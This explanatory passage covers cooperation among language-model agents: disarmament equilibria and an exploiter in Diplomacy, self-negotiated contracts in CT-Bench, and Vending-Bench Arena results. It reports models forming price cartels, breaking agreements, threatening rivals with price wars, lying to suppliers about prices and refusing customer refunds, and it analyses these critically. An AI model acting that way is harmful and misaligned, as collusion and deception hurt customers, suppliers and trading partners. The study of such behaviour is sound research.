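The first applies to six or more players, each with a home centre and a neutral centre nearby. Each player claims its neutral centre, waits until an agreed year and then disbands all its units. If one player deviates, the others seize its centres. This plan is an equilibrium for any agreed year except two years before the end, when a deviator could seize undefended centres and the others would have too little time to retaliate. Disarming a year earlier is always better for at least one player and worse for none.

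The better equilibria also require more cooperation to enforce. If everyone waits until the last winter to disarm, the only tempting deviation is to disarm too soon, and the others can easily punish that by taking the empty centres. If everyone disarms early, a deviator can rebuild its army and attack, so the disarmed players have to rearm and coordinate a response.

The second theorem shows that the game can contain a bargaining problem. The researchers added a player so that two players bordered the same neutral centre. Giving the centre to either player is an efficient equilibrium, but each prefers the equilibrium in which it gets the centre. Players that agree on disarmament can still fight over who gets it.

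Mukobi and colleagues then had language models play ten-year games on the full map, with three rounds of messages per turn. They scored each group by the product of the players' points, the many-player version of the Nash product. GPT-4 scored highest, and it and Claude 2.0 did better than players that moved at random, but many of the other models did not.

To find out whether a cooperative group could defend itself, the researchers built an exploiter that worked as follows:

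1. It began by playing as the GPT-4 agent did.
2. After three years, or once the other players had ten or fewer units in total, it switched to a program trained to win ordinary Diplomacy and started taking centres.
3. When it held more than ten centres, or two years were left, it disarmed and collected points.

A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The language models kept disarming while a neighbour attacked them, failed to organise a joint defence and continued to attribute peaceful motives to the attacker. When two players used the exploiting strategy, the less successful one gained less than a lone exploiter, because the two had to share the conquered centres and were not designed to work together.

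The researchers ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They also measured the exploiter's gain over its usual score, which isn't the same as its victims' loss relative to an equilibrium. But the test shows that these groups had disarmed without the threat that makes disarmament stable in the first theorem.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

A binding contract can replace retaliation. In the five-agent resource game, an agent gains 5.76 in one round by taking 3.6 units instead of 1.2. If all five sign a contract that fines anyone who takes more than 1.2 units, a fine above 5.76 makes cooperation the best reply, even in a single round. Only the defector pays the fine, so the punishment doesn't harm the other agents.

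The contract should take effect only if everyone signs. Suppose four agents sign and choose their joint catch as one player, while the fifth stays out. The group and the outsider then play the two-agent game, in which each side takes 4 units and earns 16. The outsider keeps its 16, but the signers split theirs four ways and get 4 each, the same as they would have earned without a contract. If the contract needs all five signatures, each agent earns 7.2 if everyone signs and 4 if anyone refuses, so each has a good reason to sign.

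*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write useful contracts. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a version of Colored Trails, the chip-trading game described earlier. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue chips, and each also has 2 green chips for neutral squares. Players score nothing unless they reach the goal, which earns them 20 points plus 5 for each chip they have left.

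In the main experiments, players could promise to pay for each other's squares but could later break the promise. On *mutually dependent* boards, neither player could finish without the other. On *asymmetric* boards, Red could finish alone but Blue needed help. On *independent* boards, both could finish alone.

The researchers compared these unenforced promises with three kinds of contract, which the players had up to eight turns to negotiate before the game started:

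- In a *programmatic trading* contract, the players agree on which squares each will pay for. A separate language model writes the terms as structured data, and both players must accept them. The game then makes the payments automatically, and a player that can't pay scores zero.
- In a *natural-language trading* contract, the players negotiate over the same terms, but the conversation itself serves as the contract. The separate model rereads it at every turn and decides whether it covers the move.
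- In a *points* contract, a player promises up to 20 of its points to the other, payable when the player that made the promise reaches the goal.

Six models from four providers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, they earned 77% of the maximum joint score on average, and both players finished 60% of the time. They broke 32% of their promises to pay, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

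On the asymmetric boards, no model found a deal that left both players better off than playing alone. A model can still get a high joint score without such deals. Meta's Llama Maverick earned 97% of the maximum, and both players finished on 95% of all boards. Blue must therefore have finished on at least 36 of the 40 asymmetric boards, but Red never gained from helping Blue.

To see what Red could have asked for, suppose it can finish alone in six moves and Blue is one red chip short. Without a deal, Red gets 70 and Blue gets 0. If Red pays for one of Blue's squares and asks for nothing, Red gets 65 and Blue gets 75. The total is then 140, which is 70 more than without a deal, so the Nash bargaining solution gives each side a gain of 35, for final scores of 105 and 35. A points contract could raise Red's score only to 85, because Blue can promise at most 20 points. With a trading contract,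 Red would have to find a new route through blue squares and get Blue to pay for them.

Programmatic trading contracts raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the mutually dependent boards, both players finished 79% of the time, up from 61%. But on the asymmetric boards, nearly all the benefit went to the weaker side, Blue, whose average score rose by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models didn't find the new routes that would have let Red profit and agreed to balanced terms instead. In 49% of the programmatic trading contracts on these boards, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares.

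Natural-language contracts did worse than no contract on the mutually dependent boards, where both players finished only 46% of the time. The terms were about as generous as in the programmatic version, and the researchers report that the model interpreting them was highly accurate. The problem was that both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, and each player needed two. Players with a programmatic contract usually made further deals to fill the gap, but those with a natural-language contract proposed fewer than half as many and tended to refuse them, saying they already had a contract.

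The study covers two-player, one-off games between identical models, and every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once per contract type. It shows that a contract can help a model cooperate with a copy of itself. A company would also want to know how well its agent's contracts work when another developer's agent looks for loopholes in them.

### What enforcement leaves open

A binding contract is very effective at preventing one kind of exploitation, in which one agent does its part first and the other takes the benefit and then refuses to do its own.

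However, enforcing a contract does not improve bad terms. In the two-agent resource game, each agent earns 16 without a contract, so it should sign any contract that gives it more. If a contract lets the first agent take 2.7 units and the second take 3.3, they earn 16.2 and 19.8. This contract is efficient and binding, but the second agent gets almost all the gain from cooperating. If the first agent miscalculates and signs for 2.5 units, it earns 15, and the contract binds it to a worse result than having no contract.

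In CT-Bench, the models often signed lopsided points contracts. On the asymmetric boards, only one player received points in 39% of cases, and in 74% with the two Qwen models. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer on these boards, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average. These splits aren't necessarily exploitation, since Red could finish alone.

Contracts can also be incomplete. If the buyer and supplier of the machine part sign a contract for 240 that doesn't mention a delivery date, the supplier can save money by delivering late. The natural-language contracts in CT-Bench had a similar gap, although there the players harmed themselves by treating an incomplete agreement as complete. A longer contract covers more cases, but a careless agent is more likely to misread part of it.

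A contract also preserves the effects of lies told before it was signed. If the supplier invents another customer to get a price of 270, the contract binds the buyer to that price. The parties could add a clause that cancels the deal if a stated fact proves false, but the clause helps only if someone can check the fact.

### Agreements at other people's expense

A deal can also be efficient for two agents at the expense of people who have no part in it. The two-agent resource game can be read as a market with two sellers who have no costs, where the amount each agent takes is the amount it sells and the value of a unit is its price. If the sellers cut their sales from 4 units each to 3, their joint profit rises from 32 to 36. The buyers' total gain is half the square of the total quantity sold, so it falls from 32 to 18, a loss of 14 compared with the sellers' gain of 4.

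Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the AI testing company Andon Labs, lets language models make this kind of agreement. For a simulated year, each model runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals and tries to finish with as much money as possible. The models can email each other under human pseudonyms and complain to a "management" that never steps in.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed to sell bottled water. Each paid $1.50 per bottle, and Inc. Russia reports that Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. As soon as they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus sold no water overnight and matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then asked the management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

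Undercutting was a best reply to a rival that kept its word. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day in total and go to the cheapest machine. When all three sellers charge $2.15, each makes $6.50 a day. A seller that drops to $2.14 makes $19.20 a day until the others respond. The broken promise saved customers only a cent per bottle.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. According to Inc. Russia, Opus broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus still finished behind Sol. TechFeed puts the final balances at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi.

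Opus also used rewards and threats to keep prices up. It sold goods wholesale to its rivals, offered discounts only to those that charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war against those that refused. A conditional cooperator uses the same tactics to protect itself from defectors, but here rivals "defected" by charging customers less.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that not every model colluded in an earlier set of five arena runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price agreements. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted them, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable wrote in its reasoning, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant."

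In September's four games, none of the three newest models took part in a cartel. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. It also refused refunds to customers. A developer that stops its agent from fixing prices therefore still has to check how the agent treats suppliers and customers.

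These are observations from a few games, and the models knew they were in a simulation. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also faced different rivals, so the change between them may be partly due to the rivals. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* gives some evidence of collusion elsewhere. In its simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, every model tested used the message channel to agree on price floors.

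Enforceable contracts would make this problem worse. If Sol had signed one promising to charge at least $2.15, it could not have undercut the others, and the cartel would have held. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, and any system that automatically enforces contracts between agents would need to refuse them too.

The designer of a cooperative agent also has to decide whose payoffs its welfare function includes. In the two-seller market, an agent that adds up only the sellers' profits prefers selling 3 units each, for a total of 36, to selling 4 each, for a total of 32. If it includes the buyers, the totals are 54 and 64, so the same rule would lead it to reject the cartel.
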